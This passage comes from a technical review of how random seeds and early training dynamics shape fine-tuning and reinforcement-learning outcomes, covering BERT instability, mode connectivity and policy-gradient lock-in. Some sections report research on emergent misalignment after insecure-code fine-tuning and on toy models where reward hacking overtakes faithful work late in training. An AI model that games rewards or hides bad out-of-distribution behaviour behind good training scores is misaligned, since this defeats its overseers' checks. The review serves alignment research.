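Other work from the same period dealt with a more basic problem, that some fine-tuning runs learned almost nothing. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four tasks. They varied one seed for the initial weights of the new output layer and another for the data order, and trained a model for every combination, 25 by 25 on each of three small datasets and 15 by 15 on a larger one. The new layer has only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, or 0.0006 percent.

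Initialisation and data order contributed about equally to the variation. On MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation was 6.1 points over all runs and 5.8 or 5.9 points among runs that shared one of the two seeds. If each seed contributed separately and equally, fixing one would halve the variance and reduce the standard deviation to about 4.3 points. It hardly fell, so the outcome must depend mostly on the combination of seeds, and a data order that works well with one initial layer can fail with another. Some seeds were exceptions, including one initialisation that came in the top three on all four tasks.

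On the small datasets, some runs scored about the same as a model that always gives the most common answer. Dodge and colleagues could often recognise the worse runs early in training and recommended stopping them.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) traced much of this instability to problems with optimisation. In the failed runs, even the training loss stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from giving each of two labels a probability of one half. These models had failed to fit the training data, rather than fitting it with a different rule. The gradients in their lower layers had almost vanished, so most of the network had stopped learning.

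Part of the problem was that the standard BERT recipe left out a correction in Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update. With the usual settings, the correction multiplies the step size at update t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t),

which is 0.32 at the first update and 0.15 at the tenth. Without it, the earliest steps were several times too large. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 0.8 points on MRPC, from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), and from 4.5 to 2.7 on RTE (a small dataset similar to MNLI).

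They also tested the common belief that small datasets are unstable in themselves, and found that the extra failures came from too few updates. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and kept to three passes, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have required, the variation fell almost to its original level, though the models still generalised less well.

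The remaining variation was between runs that reached almost the same training loss but performed differently on held-out examples. Some of this is test-set noise. RTE has only 278 held-out questions, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, about as much as remained with the improved recipe. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base on MRPC to separate this noise from real differences between runs. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, and an estimated 0.21 and 2.08 after removing test-set noise. Noise therefore explained most of the variation between BERT-base runs but little of the variation between BERT-large runs.

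Poor optimiser settings don't explain the HANS result, however. McCoy and colleagues used BERT-base, which Mosbach and colleagues confirmed is stable with the old recipe, and none of the 100 runs failed on MNLI. The improved recipe makes in-distribution scores more consistent, but those were already consistent in the HANS experiment.

### Whether the runs end in separate basins

If two fine-tuned models follow different rules, one can ask whether they occupy separate basins of the loss or just different spots in the same one. A common test is linear mode connectivity. Take the weights θ_A and θ_B of two trained models and evaluate the mixtures

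θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

The models are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along this straight line. If it rises in the middle, the height of the barrier is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

which is how far the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses.

Earlier work on image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are linearly connected, which suggested that the pretrained weights determine a single basin for all later runs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions in text classification. They compared the five MNLI models from McCoy and colleagues that did best on the HANS word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI data and still found barriers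 between the two groups, although models within each group were well connected.

They then sorted the models into clusters using only the barriers between them, not their HANS scores. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Cluster membership predicted a model's HANS score far better than the main rival explanation, the sharpness of its minimum. The same split appeared when models were trained to recognise duplicates among 400,000 question pairs, so it doesn't require a small dataset. Common shortcuts can survive in a large dataset if few examples contradict them.

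This result is consistent with both opposing forces. As Juneja and colleagues put it, a pretrained model seems to favour a small set of basins. The runs did not all end in one place, but they also did not end in a hundred unrelated places, as they might have without a shared start. Models near the border between clusters behave in intermediate ways, so the division isn't perfectly clean. The MNLI clusters also differed somewhat in their ordinary MNLI performance.

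Juneja and colleagues also tracked the question-pair models during training. Models well inside a cluster moved closer to its centre, while some of the shortcut-using models near the border drifted towards the cluster that generalised better. A checkpoint can therefore help predict which rule the final model will follow. SFT can trap a run early because the loss surface has more than one basin, even though the model does not influence its own training data.

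This also applies to image models. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes image classifiers trained on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a coloured box, that reveals the label, and then fine-tuned on pictures without it. Linearly connected models behaved identically on images that separated the cue from the real content, while models with a barrier between them used different mechanisms. Fine-tuning with a large enough learning rate produced such barriers, so whether runs leave the basin they start in may depend as much on the training settings as on the kind of data.

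### Three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model

BERT is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning it required a new output layer with random weights, which fine-tuning a modern chat model doesn't. In a more recent preprint from a Greek company, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (August 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. This mixture-of-experts model activates only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead. The run made one pass over about 59,000 examples, or roughly 1,850 updates. The seed set the starting values of the added matrices and the data order.

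| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the two researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions because of it. But the language of the reasoning didn't change, and its length varied only between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that the Greek share has little room to vary because it is at its maximum, so the length is better evidence of stability.

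The average gives equal weight to mathematics, commonsense and logic, so the drop in logic accounts for nearly 7 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. That drop may reflect a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. The logic questions require an answer of true, false or unknown, and in one configuration a change of seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 percent without affecting the other two classes. The model had mostly switched its default from "true" to "unknown". The differences between seeds here were largely in habits, such as what to answer when uncertain or whether to end with the requested line. With every seed, the model learned to reason in Greek, the habit that the training examples demonstrated most consistently. If such a model goes on to RL, its accidental habits become part of the starting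 policy.

Three runs are too few to estimate the size of the variation well. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. With the same standard deviation from ten runs, the interval would be about 3 to 8. Both calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve, but two scores near 76 and one at 68.7 look more like the results of a process that usually succeeds and occasionally fails. The failure rate is just as uncertain, since one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

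Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Comparing the variances of two training stages is harder, because both variance estimates are imprecise. In the mixture-of-experts design, small changes may also send tokens to different sub-networks, but it is unclear whether this increases the variation.

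### Seed differences in emergent misalignment

For alignment, a change in what a model will do matters more than a few points on a test. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data contain no examples of how to respond to those questions, so one would expect this behaviour to differ between seeds.

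In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both copies complete 240 neutral prompts three times, and had another model score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both seeds. Three met it with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

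In the three borderline models, where the difference was significant with only one seed, the insecure copies scored worse with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure copy scored 0.99 points worse with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, and only the second difference was significant. The drops for the other two models were 1.34 and 2.29 points, and 0.34 and 1.00 points. The seed therefore changed the size of the effect, sometimes by a factor of two or more, but it did not change the direction in any of the five affected models. Two runs per model are too few to estimate how often a reversal would occur.

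Part of the difference may be timing. The runs lasted only about 40 updates, and misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at update 24 with one seed and at update 12 with the other. If seeds mainly change how quickly a model becomes misaligned, stopping every run at the same update will make the runs look more different than they would after longer training. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early to avoid the misalignment, but the best stopping point evidently depends on the seed.

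Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a deeper kind of path dependence and didn't find it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping to push runs into different minima. They then looked for a run that had a lower training loss than another but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. The largest such gap kept shrinking as they evaluated more samples, as measurement noise would. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

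They also found that the model's internal activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how aligned the answers were afterwards, which suggests that the pretrained model partly shaped the outcome. This is evidence for low path dependence, but the schedule experiment covered only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment.

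An overall misalignment score could also hide differences between such runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often had quite different rates of each kind. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so its results can't show how much these rates would change if the same model were fine-tuned on the same data again.

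## How on-policy reinforcement learning can lock in early behaviour

An SFT run can settle early on one rule because learning that rule removes most of the error from which the model would have learned another. RL can also settle early through lock-in, in which a behaviour's small early lead grows by itself. In simple models of RL with only a few actions, one can calculate when such a lead grows, how fast, and whether it lasts.

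### One training step

Suppose a model has three methods for attempting a maths problem. Methods A and B both lead to the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while method C fails and earns 0. The model currently chooses A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.7.

At each training step, the model samples a group of responses, say ten. In a typical group, two responses use A, one uses B and seven use C. An automatic checker gives the three responses that use A or B a reward of 1 and the seven that use C a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.3. Each response's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.7 for a correct response and −0.3 for a failure. The update makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, and the model then samples the next group from the updated policy.

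A and B are equally good, and a response that uses either one has the same advantage. But the group contains twice as many responses that use A, so the update reinforces A twice as much in total. The ratio of A to B will probably be even higher in the next group.

To calculate the push exactly, give each action i a score z_i, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

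p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The expected reward is R̄ = Σ_k p_k r_k, where r_k is the reward of action k. Raising z_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and decreases every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The effect on expected reward is therefore

∂R̄/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_k p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − R̄).

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the logit of action i moves by its probability p_i times its advantage. Supervised training towards a fixed target q uses the cross-entropy gradient, which moves the logit by q_i − p_i. The two updates give opposite results when the target is an equal mix of A and B.

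| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Policy gradient on the logit | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| Cross-entropy gradient towards half A, half B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

When two actions are equally good, the policy gradient favours the one that is already more likely, because it scales each action's update by that action's current probability. In one example, a model starts out twice as likely to choose action A as the equally good action B. One policy-gradient step of size 1 raises that ratio to 2.15. A cross-entropy step of the same size lowers it to 1.81, because cross-entropy subtracts the current probability from the target probability and so raises the most underrated actions the most.

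The model therefore learns rare actions slowly even without bad luck in sampling. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for exact gradients, which account for every action whether or not the model samples it. Training for any fixed length of time gives nearly the same policy under two reward functions that differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start.

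### How far an early lead can grow

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the growth in the example is a general pattern. The paper treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each of which covers every kind of prompt, and lets RL change only the mixture weights. The weights come from a softmax, so the equation above still applies, with r_i as the average reward of policy i on the training tasks.

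With exact gradients, very small steps and rewards that are not all equal, the weight of every policy with less than the maximum reward goes to zero. If policies A and B share the maximum reward and A starts out more likely than B, the ratio p_A/p_B increases at every moment of training.

The proof of this amplification result is short if one follows v_i = exp(−z_i) in place of the logit. Substituting it into the gradient gives

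dv_i/dt = −(r_i − R̄) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The right-hand side depends on the action's reward but not on its own probability, so v_A and v_B fall at the same speed when A and B have equal rewards. Their difference c = v_B − v_A never changes. The ratio of the probabilities is

p_A/p_B = v_B/v_A = 1 + c/v_A.

As long as some worse action keeps any probability, R̄ stays below the maximum reward and v_A keeps falling. The ratio therefore keeps rising.

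Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the probability or only most of it. In the three-action example, it ends up with all of it. The sum of the logits stays constant because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero. C's logit falls without limit, so another logit must rise without limit. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, v_A starts at 5 and v_B at 10, so v_B can never fall below 5. B's logit therefore can't rise without limit, so A's must. The same equations give the lead at any level of success.

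| Share of correct responses | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 |

B's probability rises at first, because both good methods take probability from C, and falls only once C has little left. Most of the narrowing happens after the model already succeeds nine times out of ten, and it is slow because the advantages shrink as the average reward approaches the maximum. Late in the run, doubling A's lead takes about four times as much training.

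*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same kind of equation but argues for a stronger conclusion, that maximising expected reward makes ratios between outcomes grow exponentially and irreversibly, whatever the optimisation algorithm. Exponential growth would require the difference between the two pushes to stay constant, but it shrinks as the average reward rises. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the exact gradient changes nothing. The algorithm also matters. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the ratio between two equally rewarded actions stays fixed under natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step to account for how the logits affect the probabilities. Maximising expected reward therefore doesn't produce the amplification by itself; it comes from combining a softmax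 with the ordinary gradient.

### The starting policy and the luck of the draw

These results use exact gradients, so they show how the outcome depends on the starting policy but not how it varies with the sampling seed. In a 2026 LessWrong post, researchers at Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before RL affects what it learns, used a toy model to separate the effects of the starting policy and the seed.

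Their policy is a softmax over three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. They first trained it with the exact gradient from several starting points. Whichever of the two good actions was more likely at the start came to dominate. They then started every run from a policy that gave the good actions equal probability and trained on samples. The exact gradient would have kept those probabilities equal, so any difference between these runs had to come from sampling. The runs diverged, and many ended with a clear preference for one of the good actions. They differed less with larger batches and with smaller, more numerous steps.

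If the good methods A and B each have a probability of 0.15 and the model samples eight responses in its first group, there is a 43 percent chance that the group contains one method but not the other. Training then reinforces only the method that appeared, which makes the other less likely to appear in the next group. With 64 responses, the chance of missing exactly one method is below 0.01 percent, though the two methods will still rarely appear equally often.

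Sampling luck should matter most when the starting policy gives A and B nearly equal probability. If A starts out ten times as likely as B, luck rarely reverses the order, and nearly all seeds will end up favouring A. These runs end the same way even though each has locked in an early behaviour, so one would have to change the starting policy, or push the first few updates towards B, to see the feedback loop.

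Geodesic's researchers also use the model to study differences that don't affect reward. They imagine a policy that mixes three patterns of thought. One usually fails at the task, one succeeds and is motivated by helpfulness, and one succeeds for some other reason but behaves badly outside training. The two successful patterns earn the same reward, so the equation applies to them just as it does to methods A and B. In the model, runs that started with different mixtures of these two patterns had identical success rates throughout training, so testing on the training tasks could not tell them apart. Only the run that began with more of the helpful pattern generalised well to out-of-distribution tasks.

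### When the early leader is the worse behaviour

With exact gradients, the behaviour with the higher reward eventually dominates in these models, but this can take a very long time. Geodesic's researchers consider a model that can faithfully solve 80 percent of its tasks and can also use a hack that always earns the reward. Faithful work therefore earns an average reward of 0.8, and hacking earns 1. When the two behaviours were equally likely at the start, the model learned to hack under exact gradients. When hacking was rare at the start, the model first learned to do the tasks faithfully, then turned to hacking if training went on long enough.

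The delay can be much longer than the time it takes to learn the task. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 20 percent for faithful work, 2 percent for hacking and 78 percent for failing. Faithful work has the lower advantage, 0.62 against 0.82, but its logit initially rises more than seven times as fast because it is ten times as common. With training time measured as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, solving the equations shows that faithful work passes 90 percent after about 14 units, while hacking falls below 1 percent. Hacking catches up only after about 950 units, then passes 90 percent before 1,010. A developer who examined checkpoints between 20 and 900 units would see a stable and almost entirely faithful model.

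In this example, a checkpoint predicts the next few hundred units of training very well but doesn't predict the final outcome at all. This matches a possibility Hebbar and Hubinger sketched, that a feature looks stable for most of training and then disappears. An RL run can therefore look path dependent at one stopping time but not at a later one.

Sampling makes a favourable starting point less reliable. Geodesic's researchers did many sampled runs from starting points where the exact gradient still favoured faithful work at the end of the allotted steps. Some ended in hacking because the model happened to sample the hack early and training then reinforced it.

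Shang and colleagues analyse a policy that can produce a best output, a mediocre one that is still better than the initial average, and a set of bad ones. They prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, and the time it needs to escape grows without bound as the best output's initial probability shrinks. Wrongly giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward prevents this, so the policy learns the best output sooner.

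They found a similar effect when they trained an actual language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Each prompt asked for a response that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint could leave it meeting only the easy one, while a reward only for meeting both could teach it both. In other cases the partial reward worked and the reward for meeting both failed, so a large initial gap in difficulty doesn't always trap the model.

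*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses a model that repeatedly fine-tunes on its own samples, weighted by their reward. For a softmax policy, if there is a unique best action and every action starts with nonzero probability, the model eventually converges to the best action, as it does with the ordinary policy gradient. Training on self-generated data can therefore delay the correction of an early mistake without making it permanent.

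### How sampled updates can commit for good

With sampled updates, an early mistake can become permanent under some algorithms. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compare the plain softmax policy gradient with the natural policy gradient. With exact gradients, the natural version is much faster. In a sampled run, however, the algorithm only observes the reward of the action it has just taken. The natural version that they analyse adds

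η r(a) / p(a)

to the logit of the sampled action a, where η is the step size, and leaves the other logits alone. This is correct on average over many samples. But when rewards are positive, it raises the probability of any action the model samples, including a bad one, which makes the model more likely to sample that action again.

Mei and colleagues prove that this algorithm has a positive probability of settling permanently on any available action. The plain softmax policy gradient, trained on the same kind of samples, converges to the best action, meaning that the probability of a lasting shortfall in reward goes to zero.

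They explain the difference between the plain softmax gradient and the natural policy gradient using the committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy becomes certain of an action it keeps sampling. Suppose the model happened to sample the same action a at every step. If the remaining probability, 1 − p(a), shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1, because its steps get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. The natural policy gradient keeps adding at least a fixed amount to a's logit, so the remaining probability shrinks exponentially and the rate is infinite.

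If a worse action has a rate above 1, convergence to the best action is not guaranteed. The probability that a run samples action a at every step is the product of the values of p(a) at each step. This infinite product is above zero only if the probabilities of choosing another action, 1 − p(a), have a finite sum. With the plain gradient, these probabilities shrink like 1/t, which has an infinite sum, so the run is certain to try another action eventually. With the natural gradient, they shrink exponentially and their sum is finite, so the run may never try another action.

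Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely actions with rewards of 0.5 and 1, and is trained by natural policy gradient with a step size of 1. If it samples the worse action first, the update raises that action's probability from 50 to 73 percent. Sampling it a second time raises the probability to 84 percent, and a third time to 91 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive sample gives a chance of about 24 percent that the model samples the worse action forever. Two runs with different seeds could therefore end with opposite policies, and more training would not remove the difference.

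Mei and colleagues also show that this trade-off between speed and reliability is general. In a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that can converge faster than 1/t must sometimes fail to reach the best policy. They suggest this is one reason popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which draw on the natural gradient, give such different results with different seeds. If the failures are independent, running several seeds and keeping the best is a sensible response.

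The suggestion is plausible, but the theorem applies to a much simpler problem. The main analysis has only one state, one best action, and rewards between 0 and 1 that the algorithm observes without noise. It covers small batches of fixed size as well as single samples. Mei and colleagues leave open how PPO's limits on each update would change the result.

The natural gradient reinforces the worse action in the example partly because it lacks a suitable baseline, so any positive reward makes the sampled action more likely. Mei and colleagues prove that it is certain to converge to the best action if the algorithm subtracts a baseline between the best and second-best rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group causes no update. A language model trained this way can't become more certain of a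 behaviour just by repeating it, but training also doesn't push it back towards an alternative it has stopped sampling.

### What weakens the feedback loop

Larger batches and smaller steps reduce the influence of luck. For a fixed amount of training, the variance of the random part of the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size should help about as much as halving the step size and taking twice as many steps. Geodesic's researchers changed these settings together, so their simulations don't test this. Neither change removes the influence of the starting policy, because both only bring training closer to following the exact gradient, which still favours whichever of several equally rewarded behaviours is most likely early on.

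A KL penalty changes the outcome itself. In RL from human feedback, trainers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before RL. With the reference probabilities written as ref_i, the objective is

J(p) = Σ_i p_i r_i − β Σ_i p_i log(p_i / ref_i),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each p_i equal to a constant λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

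r_i − β log(p_i / ref_i) − β = λ.

Solving for p_i gives

p*_i = ref_i exp(r_i/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_k ref_k exp(r_k/β).

Substituting this back into the objective gives J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*), so p* is the only optimum. Every run with the same reference, rewards and β has the same optimum, whatever it sampled early on.

The ratio between two actions at the optimum is

p*_A / p*_B = (ref_A / ref_B) exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

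If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference policy. In the worked example with β = 0.2, the optimum is about 66 percent A, 33 percent B and 1.5 percent C, so A stays twice as likely as B and doesn't take over. At the optimum, the penalty removes the influence of luck but preserves any preference the model got from pretraining and SFT.

During training, the penalty effectively lowers the reward of actions that have become more common than they are under the reference. If A had by chance become eight times as likely as B, its effective reward would be lower than B's by 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, and A's lead would start to shrink.

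When rewards differ, the penalty can make an early disadvantage permanent. In the hacking example, the reference makes faithful work ten times as likely as hacking, and any β above about 0.087 keeps faithful work more likely at the optimum, however long training continues. The penalty would also keep a bad habit more likely than a slightly better alternative that is rarer under the reference. If trainers replace the reference with the current policy partway through training, any preference that arose by luck becomes part of the new reference.

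An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions, is the special case in which the reference gives every action the same probability. The optimum then makes equally rewarded actions equally likely, so it also does not depend on the starting policy. Mei and colleagues cite earlier proofs that exact-gradient training with this bonus converges to that optimum exponentially fast.

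The effect of an entropy bonus depends, however, on what counts as an action. Sinha and colleagues describe a grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 lead to another with the same reward. A bonus for spreading probability over paths would favour the first goal by five to one, so the policy would choose it 83 percent of the time. In their experiment, GRPO with an entropy bonus eventually chose it nearly 100 percent of the time, possibly because the bonus was too weak or worked differently from the one in this calculation.

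Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, p_i. The logits then move in proportion to q_i − p_i, where q_i is the outcome's share of the total reward. This is the cross-entropy gradient again, even though the model still trains on its own samples. In the worked example, it would push B harder than A. On-policy data alone therefore does not produce a self-reinforcing lead, because the effect also depends on how the update weights frequent and rare outcomes.

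Sinha and colleagues tested the remedy on language-model problems that have several valid answers. Using five seeds, they measured the share of valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained model. Across three types of problem, GRPO with a KL penalty recovered 16, 32 and 10 percent, and the modified version recovered 44, 90 and 61 percent. This supports the idea that frequency weighting narrows what a model produces, but it doesn't show whether different runs would narrow to different answers.

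### Why language models may behave differently

The worked example gives each action its own logit. In a language model, responses share weights, so reinforcing one also changes the probabilities of others. Shang and colleagues model this by giving each output a list of features, so that an update on one output also moves the logits of outputs with similar features. Let s be the similarity between methods A and B, from −1 to 1, and suppose that C resembles neither. The pushes on A and B become 0.14 + 0.07s and 0.07 + 0.14s, so A's lead over B grows at a rate proportional to 1 − s. If the two methods have nearly identical features, B's logit rises almost as fast as A's. If s is below −0.5, B's logit falls even though B earns the maximum reward. Shang and colleagues prove that when the best output and a mediocre one have opposed features, training may never reach the best one.

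Shared parameters can also create traps that more training can't escape. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two locations. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per turn, staying on the right carries none, and moving carries a penalty of 2. If future penalties matter enough, the best policy is always to go right. But suppose the agent must use the same probability of going right in both locations. When that probability is low, an agent that moves right will probably go straight back and incur the moving penalty twice. Raising the probability slightly therefore increases the total penalty, so even exact gradients push it to zero, and the agent stays on the left for good. This trap wouldn't exist if the policy could choose separately in each location.

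Other differences could make luck less important in language models. Geodesic's model has a single task, while language model training usually covers thousands of prompts. If a habit such as checking an answer appears across all these prompts, each batch gives many chances to sample it, and good and bad luck may largely cancel out. A particular solution to one hard problem gets far fewer chances. Geodesic's researchers say their toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models, although Barzdukas and colleagues have observed comparable selection in small language models that they built to be mixtures of policies.

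The starting policy may matter even more. An agent that learns a game from scratch begins with nearly random behaviour, so many strategies are about equally likely and early samples can determine which one it learns. A pretrained language model begins with strong preferences, which should make many RL runs from the same checkpoint lock in the same behaviours. If this is right, changing the random seed should affect agents that learn from scratch more than language models, even though the policy gradient is the same.

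## Differences between repeated runs when agents learn by reinforcement from scratch

Most of the evidence for high variance in RL comes from agents that start with random weights and learn to play video games or to move a simulated body. Robert Kirk referred to papers of this kind when he argued that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not. Runs with identical settings often end with very different scores. But later work traced much of that variation to specific faults in the algorithms, some of which are rare or absent when RL starts from a pretrained language model.

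### Identical settings, different scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Only the random seed differed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

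That p-value makes the result look more typical than it is. All ten runs came from the same procedure, so a random split should produce a value this low only about once in 600 times. But there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and anyone who looks through them has a fair chance of finding a striking difference. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often. The result still mattered because every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out.

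The variation also depended heavily on the algorithm. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average return (total reward per attempt) was 2,854 to 3,076 with TRPO and 607 to 2,370 with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which reuses stored experience. Henderson and colleagues found TRPO and PPO the most stable of the four algorithms they tested, although both train only on fresh data from the current policy. Such on-policy training is therefore not enough on its own to make results erratic. But DDPG agents also collect their own data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

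Small differences in implementation also had large effects. With the same settings, three published implementations of TRPO had average returns of about 1,940, 830 and 210 on HalfCheetah over five runs each. The first was clearly better than the other two, whose difference could be due to chance. Two laboratories that believed they were using the same method could therefore have trained very different agents.

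Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a few runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly sampled small sets of these runs to see what a paper with only a few might have reported. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, and even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a 20 percent difference. The median was part of the problem, because averaging the middle half of all scores gave much narrower confidence intervals.

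In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover in Gazebo, a standard robotics simulator. Five runs with the same seed had identical weights at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, which gives a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 7.05 percent. The simulator's seed was the same in all ten runs, so the variation came from randomness in the learner. With only five differently seeded runs, the true coefficient could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 percent, assuming that returns follow a bell curve.

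Adding a fixed bonus to the reward for every attempt would lower the drone's coefficient of variation without changing how it flies, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with one from SFT. The three SFT runs that taught a model to reason in Greek had a coefficient of about 6 percent, but that doesn't mean SFT and RL vary equally.

Scores can also hide differences in behaviour. In a swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found that an agent could curl up and flail and still earn a return of about 130, so its learning curve looked like that of a successful agent. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that RL algorithms can converge to a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. Agents from two runs with equal returns may therefore have learned different things, as BERT models with equal scores on ordinary sentence pairs did.

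### What the variation is made of

If two identical agents differ in a single action, they encounter slightly different situations afterwards, so their weights change differently and their later actions differ too. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "cascading effect". They studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. They fixed every source of randomness in an agent learning the Atari game Breakout, then let one vary at a time: rounding on the graphics processor, the game itself, exploratory actions, initial weights or the selection of stored experience for each update. They found that a single source could substantially change performance, but each group had only five runs, too few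 to rank the sources reliably.

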